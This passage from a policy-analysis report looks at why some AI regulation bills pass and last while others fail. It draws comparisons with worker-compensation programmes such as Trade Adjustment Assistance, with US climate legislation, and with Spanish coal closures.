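Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone keeps working, and that nobody works less or leaves the country because of the tax. If engineers can move to London, the tax is harder to collect, and clerks who cannot find any work lose more than they do in the model. Jackson and Kanik also point out that part of the gain may go to owners of scarce inputs such as chips, energy and land, so "engineers" should include these owners. A workable scheme that taxed them could rely less on wages, but it would still have to tax people and firms outside the AI companies. Those people and firms would have a reason to oppose a bill that compensated workers at their expense, even though many of them have no objection to safety testing.

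### Trade Adjustment Assistance as a precedent

The United States has tried compensating workers to win their support for a policy that might eliminate their jobs. In 1962 Congress gave President Kennedy authority to cut tariffs and created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in the same act. The AFL-CIO union federation supported the act. Workers had to show that imports had harmed them mainly because of a tariff cut, and the government approved no worker's claim until 1969. Union leaders came to call the programme "burial insurance". Congress loosened the test in 1974, but by then the AFL-CIO had turned against free trade. This illustrates the commitment problem, since the tariff cuts took effect but workers went years without the promised compensation.

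Groups of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor, and investigators decided whether the workers had lost their jobs because of imports or a move of production abroad. Those who qualified could get training and up to about two and a half years of income support. The programme excluded most service workers for much of its history, and it never covered workers just because a machine had replaced them. Its authority to approve new groups lapsed on 1 July 2022, so a factory worker laid off that August because of imports got less help than one laid off a year earlier.

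Congress has also used TAA to win votes for trade legislation. The 2002 act that gave President George W. Bush new trade negotiating authority also expanded the programme, and it passed the House by 215 to 212. The same approach nearly failed in 2015. The Senate had combined the two measures, and the House voted on each part separately, with both required to pass. Many Democrats who supported TAA voted against it because stopping the trade authority mattered more to them than securing compensation, and it lost by 126 to 302. House leaders then separated the measures. Trade authority passed alone by 218 to 208, and TAA passed a week later.

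The programme may still have softened the political reaction to job losses. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) compares changes in President Bush's share of the vote across US counties between 2000 and 2004. Job losses caused by foreign competition reduced his support more than other job losses did, but the effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for TAA. The study measured votes for an incumbent, not opinions about trade, and TAA approvals were not random across counties. It suggests that compensation can reduce how much voters punish an incumbent for a policy already in force. That would help a law survive, but the study does not show that compensation helps a law pass.

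Studies disagree on whether the programme helped the workers themselves. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that participants were earning less after four years than similar unemployed people, and estimated a net cost to society of about $54,000 per participant. But people who enter a retraining programme may have had worse prospects to begin with. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) dealt with this problem by using differences in how often investigators approved petitions, which meant that similar workers were accepted or rejected partly by luck. Among about 300,000 displaced workers, those whose petitions succeeded earned roughly $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the annual advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's study has the stronger design, but a benefit that fades within ten years would suit workers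 facing a one-off shock better than those facing a technology that keeps improving.

### Wage insurance

TAA also contained a small wage insurance scheme for workers aged 50 and over. If they took a new job that paid less than the old one, and no more than $50,000 a year, the government paid half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A machinist who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would have got $5,000 a year. Wage insurance rewards taking a job quickly because it starts when somebody finds work, which is when unemployment benefit stops.

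Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after reaching the qualifying age for wage insurance. Eligibility raised the chance of being employed over the next two years by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points, and total earnings over four years by about $18,000. Most of the gain came from shorter spells without work. They estimate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

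A Canadian trial in the 1990s found a smaller effect. In *Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (1999), Bloom and colleagues randomly offered some displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by about four percentage points. Random assignment makes this the more reliable of the two studies, but it covered workers of all ages, and older Americans facing long unemployment may have had more to gain from the incentive.

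Wage insurance for workers displaced by AI would need a rule for whose losses count. California's new layoff notices could provide a starting point, because they will identify jobs that an employer says technology replaced. Their reliability would depend on who funded the insurance. Employers could label ordinary layoffs as technological to help departing staff if taxpayers paid, but would have a strong incentive to blame the economy if they had to fund it themselves. Payments would also depend on the gap between a worker's old and new wages, so the insurance would not help a graduate who had never been hired.

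### Whether parties offer compensation or restriction

In their study of 33 parliaments, Chueri and Törnberg found, as they expected, that politicians talked more about adjusting and restricting AI than about compensating people who lose out from it. They used a language model to find and classify 5,317 speeches on AI and work, and in the main test it agreed with a human coder about 98% of the time on whether a speech was relevant. Compensation made up 2.3% of the proposed responses, or 125 mentions. Nearly two thirds of these concerned income support and the rest shorter working hours.

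The parties differ mainly over whether to restrict AI. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that judged AI's effect on work described it as a threat, and the radical left most often proposed regulation. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and mostly proposed investment. The radical right's optimism is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats, the traditional party of organised labour, described threats and opportunities about equally often and proposed investment more than restriction. Greens were evenly split between the two.

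Restriction did not always mean protecting jobs. Its largest topic, at 36%, was copyright and the creative industries, so writers, actors and musicians have been getting legislators' attention as well as contracts. Safeguards against displacement made up 27%, and rules on automated management, the subject of SB 947, came last at 13%.

The figures probably understate interest in making AI companies pay, because Chueri and Törnberg count taxes meant to discourage automation as restriction. The study also ends in April 2026, before most of the American bills discussed here had reached a vote. Compensation was somewhat more common, though still rare, when they counted only speeches that dealt directly with AI and work. They suggest it could become more prominent if displacement becomes visible enough for the losers to organise.

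## US climate law from 2009 to 2025: a better-measured comparison

No AI safety bill has yet tested whether paying displaced workers wins votes. Governments have tried both compensation and sequencing in climate policy, and researchers have measured some of the results. The conflict over costs is also similar. Everyone benefits from lower emissions, mostly in the future, while the costs come early and fall on coal, oil, heavy industry and the regions that depend on them. Congress has considered two large climate bills since 2009. The first would have limited emissions and given away permits to soften the cost, but it failed in the Senate. The second subsidized clean energy and passed, but Congress repealed much of it three years later.

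### How Waxman–Markey shared out the permits

The American Clean Energy and Security Act is usually called Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have cut US greenhouse gas emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009). It would have used cap and trade, in which the government limits yearly emissions and issues permits, each for one ton, up to that limit. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that cannot.

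If a permit to emit one ton sells for $20, a factory that got one free gives up $20 by using it, so it has the same reason to cut emissions as a factory that bought its permit. The sponsors could therefore give an industry free permits as compensation without letting the country emit more. Most exemptions in AI bills, however, remove a duty along with its cost.

Analysts cited in Scientific American's *Why the Right to Emit Carbon Dioxide Is Given Away* expected the permits for 2016 to be worth between $80 billion and $108 billion. The table applies that estimate to some of the shares that Waxman and Markey (2009) offered in *Proposed Allowance Allocation* six weeks before the House voted.

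| Recipient | Share of permits | Approximate value in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Local electricity companies, to hold down customers' bills | 30% | $24–32 billion |
| Low- and moderate-income households, as cash from permit sales | 15% | $12–16 billion |
| Energy-intensive industries with foreign competitors | Just under 15% | $12–16 billion |
| Local gas companies, to hold down customers' bills | 9% | $7–10 billion |
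| Coal plants selling on the open market, and long-term power contracts | 5% | $4–5 billion |
| Oil refiners | 2% | $1.6–2.2 billion |
| Help and training for workers | 0.5% | $0.4–0.5 billion |

The utility industry recommended the formula for sharing out the coal plants' permits. Workers who lost their jobs would have received a quarter as much as refiners. But under the bill the House passed, consumers would have received about 58% of the value of all permits between 2012 and 2050, according to the Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Distribution of Allowances under the American Clean Energy and Security Act (Waxman-Markey)* (2009).

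This compensation left the cap unchanged but had an economic cost. The economist Dallas Burtraw testified to the Senate that customers with lower bills have less reason to save power, so free permits for local electricity companies would force other parts of the economy to cut emissions more, at higher cost. He accepted that the permits would reduce differences between regions, but thought a smaller allocation, for households only, would have been enough.

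The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 to 212, so four changed votes would have defeated it. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against. Those 44 came largely from farming areas and from Southern and Midwestern states that relied on coal power, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House*. The permits may well have persuaded other coal-state Democrats to vote for it, but nobody can say how many, because the House never voted on a version without them.

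### Why the Senate never voted

Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, gave up on the bill on 22 July 2010. EESI's *Senate Drops Plans for Climate Bill* reports that he had just met with the 59 senators on the Democratic side and concluded, "We know we don't have the votes." He needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of refusing to end debate, and no Republican would support the bill.

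The filibuster doesn't fully explain the bill's failure, because Reid may not have had the votes of all 59 members of his caucus. The Senate also gives a small coal state as many votes as California. Democrats had tried narrowing the bill to cover only electric utilities, but that plan could not reach 60 votes, the Associated Press (2010) reported. It would have spared refiners and manufacturers but still imposed costs on coal states.

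Some companies had also changed sides. The US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large firms and environmental groups, had campaigned for cap and trade, but BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left it in February 2010. ConocoPhillips complained that the House bill was unfair to American refiners. They would have had to hold permits for the fuel their customers burned, and their 2% share of permits would have covered little of it.

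The political scientist Theda Skocpol gave more weight to the public's role. She argued in 2013 that reformers had relied on bargains among insiders and had no organised movement in the states, while their opponents had one. The legislation's design may have made this worse, since voters would hardly notice that their electricity bills had not risen.

Unemployment was about 9.5% both when the House passed the bill and when Reid dropped it, so the recession can't explain why the bill passed the House but not the Senate, although another year of high unemployment may have made senators less willing to act. Other legislation had also come first. Columbia University's *The Policy Buffet, Part 4* (2010) mentions analysts who thought President Obama had used up his political capital on health care and financial reform. Democrats also lost their 60th Senate seat in a special election while Congress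 was still working on health care.

Regional costs explain the Democratic defections well, but they do not explain why only 8 of the 176 Republicans who voted in the House supported the bill. Many of the other 168 represented places with no coal industry to protect. Their opposition was probably as much about party or principle as about who would pay.

### Subsidies in place of a carbon price

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offered tax credits to people who bought electric cars or heat pumps, to companies that generated clean power and to factories that made batteries and solar panels. Its only direct charge on greenhouse gases applied to excess methane from large oil and gas facilities, so most polluters paid nothing for their emissions. Much of the funding came from a minimum tax on very large corporations and from lower drug prices for Medicare, so the costs did not fall on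 particular energy regions.

The credits were also larger for projects that met labor standards or were built in particular places. The developer of a large solar farm could claim 6% of its cost, 30% if the developer paid prevailing local wages and hired apprentices, and 40% if the farm was also in an area that had depended on fossil fuels.

Democrats needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia, who had already rejected a plan to pay utilities that added clean power and penalise those that did not. The final act made permanent the tax on coal that funds benefits for miners with black lung disease. It also let the government approve wind and solar projects on public land only if it kept offering oil and gas leases.

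The act passed the Senate through budget reconciliation by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and no Republican in either chamber voted for it. Democrats could have used the same procedure for a carbon tax, since it raises revenue, but subsidies suited the politics better. *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that early climate policy has no strong interest groups behind it and should concentrate on creating some.

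### What Congress repealed in 2025

The test came in July 2025, in the budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the moratorium on state AI laws. By then companies had announced many new factories, most of them in Republican-held districts.

| Beneficiaries | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Buyers of electric cars | Ended the credit on 30 September 2025, instead of after 2032 |
| Homeowners who installed solar panels, heat pumps or insulation | Ended the credits on 31 December 2025 |
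| Wind and solar developers | Limited the credits to projects that begin construction by 4 July 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| Makers of batteries, solar panels and other parts | Kept most of the credits into the 2030s, but ended those for wind parts after 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery-storage projects | Kept the credits into the 2030s, with new limits on Chinese involvement |
| Carbon-capture projects | Kept the credit, and raised it for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |
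| Oil and gas companies that would have paid the methane charge | Postponed the charge until 2034 |

Official estimates put the saving from cutting the energy credits at nearly $500 billion over ten years. That is more than the roughly $370 billion that sponsors had expected the act's whole climate part to cost, because most of the credits had no overall limit and forecasters later expected people to claim far more.

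Some early beneficiaries did have defenders. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans publicly asked their colleagues to preserve energy credits, and four Republican senators made a similar request in April. Yet none of the 21 voted against the budget bill when it first passed the House. As with the moratorium, they could not vote on the credits separately, and the bill also contained the tax cuts that mattered most to their party. The senators had more influence, and the Senate gave wind and solar developers a year to begin construction instead of the 60 days in the House version.

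The pattern fits Olson's theory fairly well. Car buyers and homeowners were numerous and unorganised, and they lost their credits first. Manufacturers, nuclear companies and oil companies interested in carbon capture had lobbyists and Republican allies, and they kept most of theirs. But President Trump's dislike of wind power would also explain some of the pattern, and nuclear power already had support in both parties.

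The act's procedure also mattered, because Democrats had passed it by simple majority and Republicans could undo it the same way, without any Democratic votes. The beneficiaries also had only three years to build influence, and many of the factories were still under construction.

### Whether voters reward a bundle

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested the idea behind the Green New Deal, a proposal to combine climate policy with social reform. In summer 2019 they showed 2,476 Americans pairs of climate packages with randomly chosen contents and asked which they preferred. Each person judged three pairs in each of two experiments, so each experiment covered 14,856 packages. Random assignment let them estimate how much each element changed a package's chance of being chosen.

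| Element of the package | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month, rather than $10 | −12 |
| Household energy costs up $55 a month, rather than $10 | −21 |

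A job guarantee therefore offset an extra $25 a month on energy bills, and nothing else on the list offset an extra $45. Retraining was the only addition aimed specifically at people who would lose from climate policy, and it had the smallest effect of the seven. This is unsurprising in a national sample, since few people work in fossil fuels. The bundles gained support mainly by offering something to a large part of the public, as a logroll does.

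Some additions also divided the parties. Government health insurance and free college raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, while affordable housing and the minimum wage had little effect on Republican support. A sponsor who needs votes from both parties would choose different additions from one who needs only a majority.

The experiment shows which of two packages people preferred, but not whether they would have preferred either one to no law. Participants saw no advertisements attacking the package, and no senator had to work out how to fund it.

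### What compensation did in Spanish coal towns

Spain provides evidence from a real election. In October 2018 its Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. About 1,700 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Those over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners would receive €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year worked. The government also promised the mining areas €250 million in support and investment over several years.

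Parliamentary elections followed in April 2019. Political scientists compared the Socialist vote in 108 coal municipalities with that in 416 others in the same three provinces, across five elections from 2008 to 2019. The two groups had followed similar trends until 2016, so the other municipalities indicate how the coal towns would have voted without the agreement. The Socialists gained about 1.8 percentage points more in the coal towns, although the party was closing the main local industry. In Margalit's study of the United States, by contrast, job losses from foreign competition reduced the president's vote.

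Payments to individual miners do not seem to explain the gain, since it was no larger in towns where more people worked in the mines. It was larger in Asturias, where mining unions were strongest. The unions had held meetings to explain the deal, and coal union representatives endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. But this part of the study compares one province with two others, so some other difference between the provinces could have produced the same result.

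The conditions were unusually favourable. Spanish coal mines depended on subsidies that EU rules already required the government to end, so the miners were choosing between closure with compensation and closure without it. The industry was small enough to make the deal affordable. The government went through with the closures, and coal's share of Spain's electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. The study that measured votes for a party did not measure whether the agreement made it easier to pass the next climate law.

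### Whether the order of policies matters

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues describe in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018) how a modest early policy can remove an obstacle to a stricter one. Their earlier report, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), names four obstacles: cost, the distribution of gains and losses, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing.

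Germany is one of their two main cases. From 2000 it guaranteed high prices for renewable power, which created companies and investors who wanted the policy to continue. The policy also helped to make solar panels cheaper, and the government raised its targets. But success brought new opposition as the surcharge that paid for the scheme rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, or from about €126 to €184 a year for a household using 3.5 megawatt-hours. The government changed the scheme to control costs, and by 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, were at least partly exempt from the surcharge.

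In California, the other case, the renewable energy industry and other green businesses helped defeat a 2010 ballot initiative against the state's climate law. The state later raised its target for renewable electricity to 50% by 2030. The EU's carbon market also suggests that concessions need not be permanent. Power companies at first received free permits but later had to buy them at auction.

Pahle and colleagues say it is very challenging in practice to show that sequencing worked. A researcher has to identify the obstacle, show how an earlier policy removed it, and show that a stricter law followed as a result. They also warn that early subsidies can create groups who defend an inefficient policy. They chose two of the world's most advanced places for climate policy, so their cases contain few failures.

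*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) makes a larger comparison. It sorts national climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon prices, across six sectors of the economy. Of the 15 countries with a national carbon price and good enough data, 12 tended to adopt it after every other type. This usually took them 5 to 18 years.

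Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had, on average, already used about 11 more of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector than countries that did not adopt one. Adopters with more earlier policies also tended to start with a higher price. The difference between adopters and other countries shrank when the researchers controlled for national characteristics such as income, and they do not claim that the earlier policies caused the carbon price. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies first to prepare for it.

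Five of the 15 countries in the sample joined the same EU carbon market, so their choices were not fully independent. The sample also leaves out Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, which were among the first countries to tax carbon, because their data were too incomplete. The published version, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters* (2022), calls the sequence a consistent pattern, but many countries with long lists of climate policies, including the United States, still have no national carbon price.

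### What carries over to AI

The survey result about household costs is encouraging for supporters of frontier safety laws, because few voters would see a testing duty on their monthly bills. Such a law should therefore avoid the largest loss of support in the experiment. The Spanish agreement suggests that a government could gain support by settling compensation with unions before jobs disappear. The repeal of the American credits suggests that a government should not rely on scattered beneficiaries to protect the benefits it has promised them.

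Compensation would be harder to fund under AI regulation than under climate law. A cap on emissions creates permits worth billions of dollars, which legislators can share among the losers. A duty to test AI models creates no comparable asset, so the money would have to come from the budget or a separate tax.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the clean-energy industry. A solar-panel maker gains from a renewable target, a carbon price and the closure of a coal plant, because each increases demand for panels. An AI auditor gains from compulsory audits but not from age checks on chatbots, and a company that sells age checks has no reason to support audits. So each AI rule might gain its own defenders without making the next one easier to pass. Subsidies for AI companies, such as South Korea's, would create a strong interest group that wants more AI, but not necessarily safer AI.

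The Spanish government could list the mines, towns and workers before it made an offer, but nobody could draw up such a list for AI, which may replace some tasks in thousands of workplaces. A government could instead offer something to everybody, as the most popular packages in the survey did, though that would cost far more than paying 1,700 miners.

AI regulation also has less time to develop in small steps. Germany and California strengthened their renewable energy policies over more than a decade, while wind turbines remained much the same product. AI has changed faster, and EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act before it passed. A programme of small steps over 10 or 15 years could build lasting support for rules about systems that nobody uses any more. Duties that do not depend on a particular design, such as reporting serious incidents, would probably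 be a more durable first step than technical standards for today's models.

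## What the cases share and where they differ

A bill can pass and still achieve little. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before the act took effect, and Congress repealed much of its largest climate law within three years. The table therefore records whether each proposal became law and how much of it remained in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Breadth | Main organised losers | Offer to the losers | Order of steps | Result | What survived |
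|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | One risk, many duties | Large developers, cloud providers | Lighter treatment of modified models | Almost all at once | Governor vetoed it | Nothing, though SB 53 followed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | One risk, few duties | Large developers | No audits, release ban or large fines | Disclosure only | Signed | All of it |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | One harm, many sectors | Employers, lenders, software firms | A distant start date; easier terms for banks and insurers | All on one date | Signed | Notices and human review, in a new law |
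| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Many subjects, light duties | Employers, technology companies | No risk assessments; relief for small firms | Several start dates | Signed at the third attempt | Too early to tell |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Whole economy | Makers of high-risk systems, model developers | Exemptions, codes of practice, late start dates | Bans, then models, then high-risk systems | Adopted | Bans and model duties; high-risk duties postponed |
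| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2024) | Whole economy | AI companies | Subsidies and very low fines | Duties in 2026, fines later | Passed | All of it, with more support for industry |
| Canada's AIDA (2022) | Whole economy, inside a privacy bill | Companies that also faced new privacy duties | Little | All at once | Died in committee | Nothing |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | One harm | None | None needed | Crimes, then platform duties | Passed | All of it |
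| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Nearly all state AI laws | States, parents, artists, safety groups | Broadband money; exemptions for two groups | All at once | Senate removed it | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Many subjects | States, safety groups, unions | Federal audits, then narrower preemption | Split into separate bills | Not enacted | Bills lapse in January 2027 |
| California SB 947 (2026) | Dismissal and discipline by software | Employers | No advance notice; contractors left out | Second attempt after a veto | Signed | Too early to tell |
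| Waxman–Markey (2009) | Whole economy | Coal, oil, heavy industry | Free permits | A cap that tightened to 2050 | Passed the House only | Nothing |
| Inflation Reduction Act (2022) | Energy, health care and taxes | Few in energy | Continued oil and gas leasing | Subsidies, with no carbon price | Passed | Most credits for manufacturers and nuclear power |

Breadth alone does not distinguish the proposals that became law from those that failed. Eight of the 13 proposals became law, and five of those eight were broad. SB 1047, which failed, dealt with a single kind of risk.

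The cost to organised groups is a better guide to whether a law survives. No law in the table that put a heavy cost on several organised groups has yet taken full effect with its original duties. The three laws that have survived intact (the TAKE IT DOWN Act, SB 53 and South Korea's law) cost such groups little or nothing.

This reasoning could be circular, since it is easy to call a cost heavy once a bill has failed. Witness lists are a fairer measure because they exist before the result. In Colorado, 15 of the 17 witnesses at the 2024 House hearing opposed the bill or wanted changes, and nobody opposed the 2026 replacement. The 2024 bill passed anyway, but its witness list did predict the trouble that followed.

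### Other explanations for the same results

A bill may fail because too many people have a chance to stop it. The Great American AI Act fits this explanation best, since it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. It was broad even for an AI bill. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035.

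The moratorium on state laws is the case that counts against this explanation, because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate and still failed. A veto point lets people stop a bill, but they also need a reason to do so. For committee chairs, that reason is sometimes to protect their jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the winner, Chuck Schumer, had not said whether he supported such a committee.

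People also disagree about whether the risk is real. That explanation fits SB 1047 best, because Newsom asked for better evidence and signed a law after his experts had reported. The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation: Bigger Is Not Always Better* describes two large and vocal camps of experts. One expects AI to equal or surpass human intelligence soon and wants policy to prepare for it. The other considers this a myth that distracts from discrimination, job losses and environmental damage. Legislators are rarely experts and have difficulty choosing between them. But the FRONTIER Act is stuck even though its sponsors, safety groups and at least two leading developers agree that catastrophic risk deserves a law. They disagree about what should happen to state laws. Doubt about the risk is also hard to separate from self-interest, because a company that would have to pay for a rule has a reason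 to find the evidence weak.

Federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, explains the moratorium's defeat well. Seventeen Republican governors opposed a clause that their own party's leaders wanted. In November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes a bipartisan agreement that Washington should oversee national and international risks. According to Keith, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia would similarly leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks to Washington. But federalism cannot explain the veto of SB 1047, since Newsom refused to leave the matter to Washington. Federalism is also partly a distributive conflict itself,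 because state officials lose power when Congress overrides their laws.

Legislators can act quickly after an incident. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent became law within months of the Grok images that prompted it. The attack on Hugging Face has had less effect so far, since neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act had become law by early December. The Grok images had identifiable victims, and almost nobody would publicly defend making them. The Hugging Face attack harmed a company, and any response to it reopened the dispute over who should regulate developers.

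Party conflict explains the climate cases better than the AI cases. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, and Republicans cut it back when they regained power. Connecticut's SB 5, by contrast, passed with large majorities, and in Utah a Republican White House stopped a Republican's bill. In 2026 both Republican-led and Democratic-led states imposed new restrictions or requirements on data centres. States had enacted 28 data-centre laws by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026).

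Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted 173 AI bills from Democratic state legislators and 84 from Republicans, according to the news site PYMNTS. But bills on intimate images and child abuse material often drew support from both parties.

### What studies of the states have found

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They estimated how likely each state was to adopt an AI law in a given year. States were less likely to do so when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. Full Democratic control of a state government and a larger economy made adoption more likely, but these results are weak (significant only at the 10% level). The governor's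 party and adoption by neighbouring states made no measurable difference.

The pandemic may explain the economic result, because it cut many legislative sessions short in spring 2020, when unemployment peaked. The study uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so its inflation result is based on only a few values.

The parties differed more clearly in how their members voted. On bills to protect consumers, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. The parties did not reliably differ on other AI bills, most of which were meant to promote the industry. Votes on AI were less partisan than other votes at first but more partisan by 2022. These figures probably understate the conflict because they come from final votes, which leaders seldom hold unless they expect to win.

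*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 386 bills from the 2025 sessions, supports the idea that cost matters. Of the 114 bills on how government manages AI, 38.6% had passed by October, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and a still lower share of bills that protect individuals, for example when insurers use AI in health-care decisions. Rules for state agencies cost private companies little, whereas limits on insurers' software face organised opposition. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted 210 bills that could affect private companies' AI, of which legislatures had passed 20. Legislators also seem to start where resistance is weakest. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* reports that they first regulate the state's own use of AI, and then harms that are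 easy to see.

Denford and colleagues also found more failures in richer and better-educated states. They suggest this is because technology companies there resist regulation and the bills are more complicated. The evidence is thin, because few bills had failed outright by October. Of the 114 bills on government, 64 were still active and 44 had passed, which leaves six. The study measured income and education, but not lobbying.

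*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a companion study by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), examines which states introduce AI bills. Younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most. Some other states lacked the money and staff to write such laws, and some, mostly Republican, did not want them.

Researchers disagree about whether a legislature's capacity matters. Parinandi and colleagues found no effect from having a more professional legislature, while *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), which studied rules on AI security, found that it mattered. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that have set up AI committees and cites a finding that such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. A state may set up a committee because it already plans to legislate, so this finding does not show that committees make laws more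 likely.

Conflict over who pays seems to be a better explanation of which duties survive than of whether a bill gets a vote. Most of the cuts to duties in California, Colorado and the EU spared a group that had complained or would have had to pay. Whether a bill reaches a vote can depend on a governor's schedule, a committee chair or, as in Canada, a prime minister's resignation.

### Four ways to regulate AI

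Supporters of one comprehensive statute can point to Laufer and colleagues' warning about rules that leave out the developer. A single statute also means that two groups that distrust each other don't have to decide who goes first. Legislatures in the EU and South Korea have already passed such statutes.

The Stimson Center argues for separate narrow laws because "AI" covers too many technologies for one framework, and the collapse of a labour market has little in common with a new biological weapon. Legislators can update a narrow law without reopening the others, and states can try different approaches. It cites Colorado's attempt to sort AI systems by risk as an example. Colorado has since abandoned much of that attempt, and other states can learn from that too. The Center also argues that waiting for a comprehensive federal law would leave people unprotected.

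Requiring disclosure first and adding stronger duties later has the best recent record in the United States. California passed a disclosure law without public opposition from OpenAI or Meta, and a year later Illinois legislators combined disclosure with compulsory audits. Legislators can also learn from published reports which tests are useful before requiring them.

The fourth position would trade preemption of state laws for federal duties. Developers badly want preemption, and Congress can grant it without spending money, so Congress could get stricter duties in return than most states would pass alone. People in states with no AI law would gain the most. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues that state rules can also conflict, since some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so. He expects some services to withdraw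 from states where compliance becomes too difficult, as Keith reports.

### Where the four positions part

Supporters of narrow laws and of disclosure need early laws to build support for later ones, or at least not reduce it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes what happened after one early law in Illinois. In 2019 the legislature required employers to tell applicants when they used AI in job interviews, and members of both parties voted for it. Two years later, legislators amended the law so that employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no means of enforcement.

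Jacobson and colleagues call the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus" because Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may accept the same rule to prevent stronger ones. One Illinois Democrat worried that a rule requiring only notice would help employers justify using the software. In the researchers' survey of state legislators, Democrats preferred binding rules and Republicans preferred softer ones. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted replied, so the case studies are better evidence than the survey.

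An industry that AI threatens can also support regulating it. In 2019, Idaho passed a law on software used to assess whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft it, since its members lose business when courts release people without bail. Supporters of narrow laws can find such allies one law at a time, but those allies may have no interest in the next law.

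The comprehensive statute and the preemption bargain depend more on promises. States had reason to doubt the promise in the FRONTIER Act, and workers who remember Trade Adjustment Assistance have reason to doubt any promise of help that would come after a law passes. Supporters of disclosure can pass a first law without such a bargain, but they are relying on a future legislature to pass the second, which nobody can guarantee.

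Critics of partial rules say the worst risks may remain. SB 53 lets a developer release a dangerous model as long as the developer reports honestly and follows its own safety framework. How much this matters depends on how a catastrophe would happen. The Stimson Center cites the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who suggests that risks may build up gradually as societies repeatedly fail to adjust to new problems. If so, laws on deepfakes and fraud would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they would do little to prevent a sudden disaster caused by a single model.

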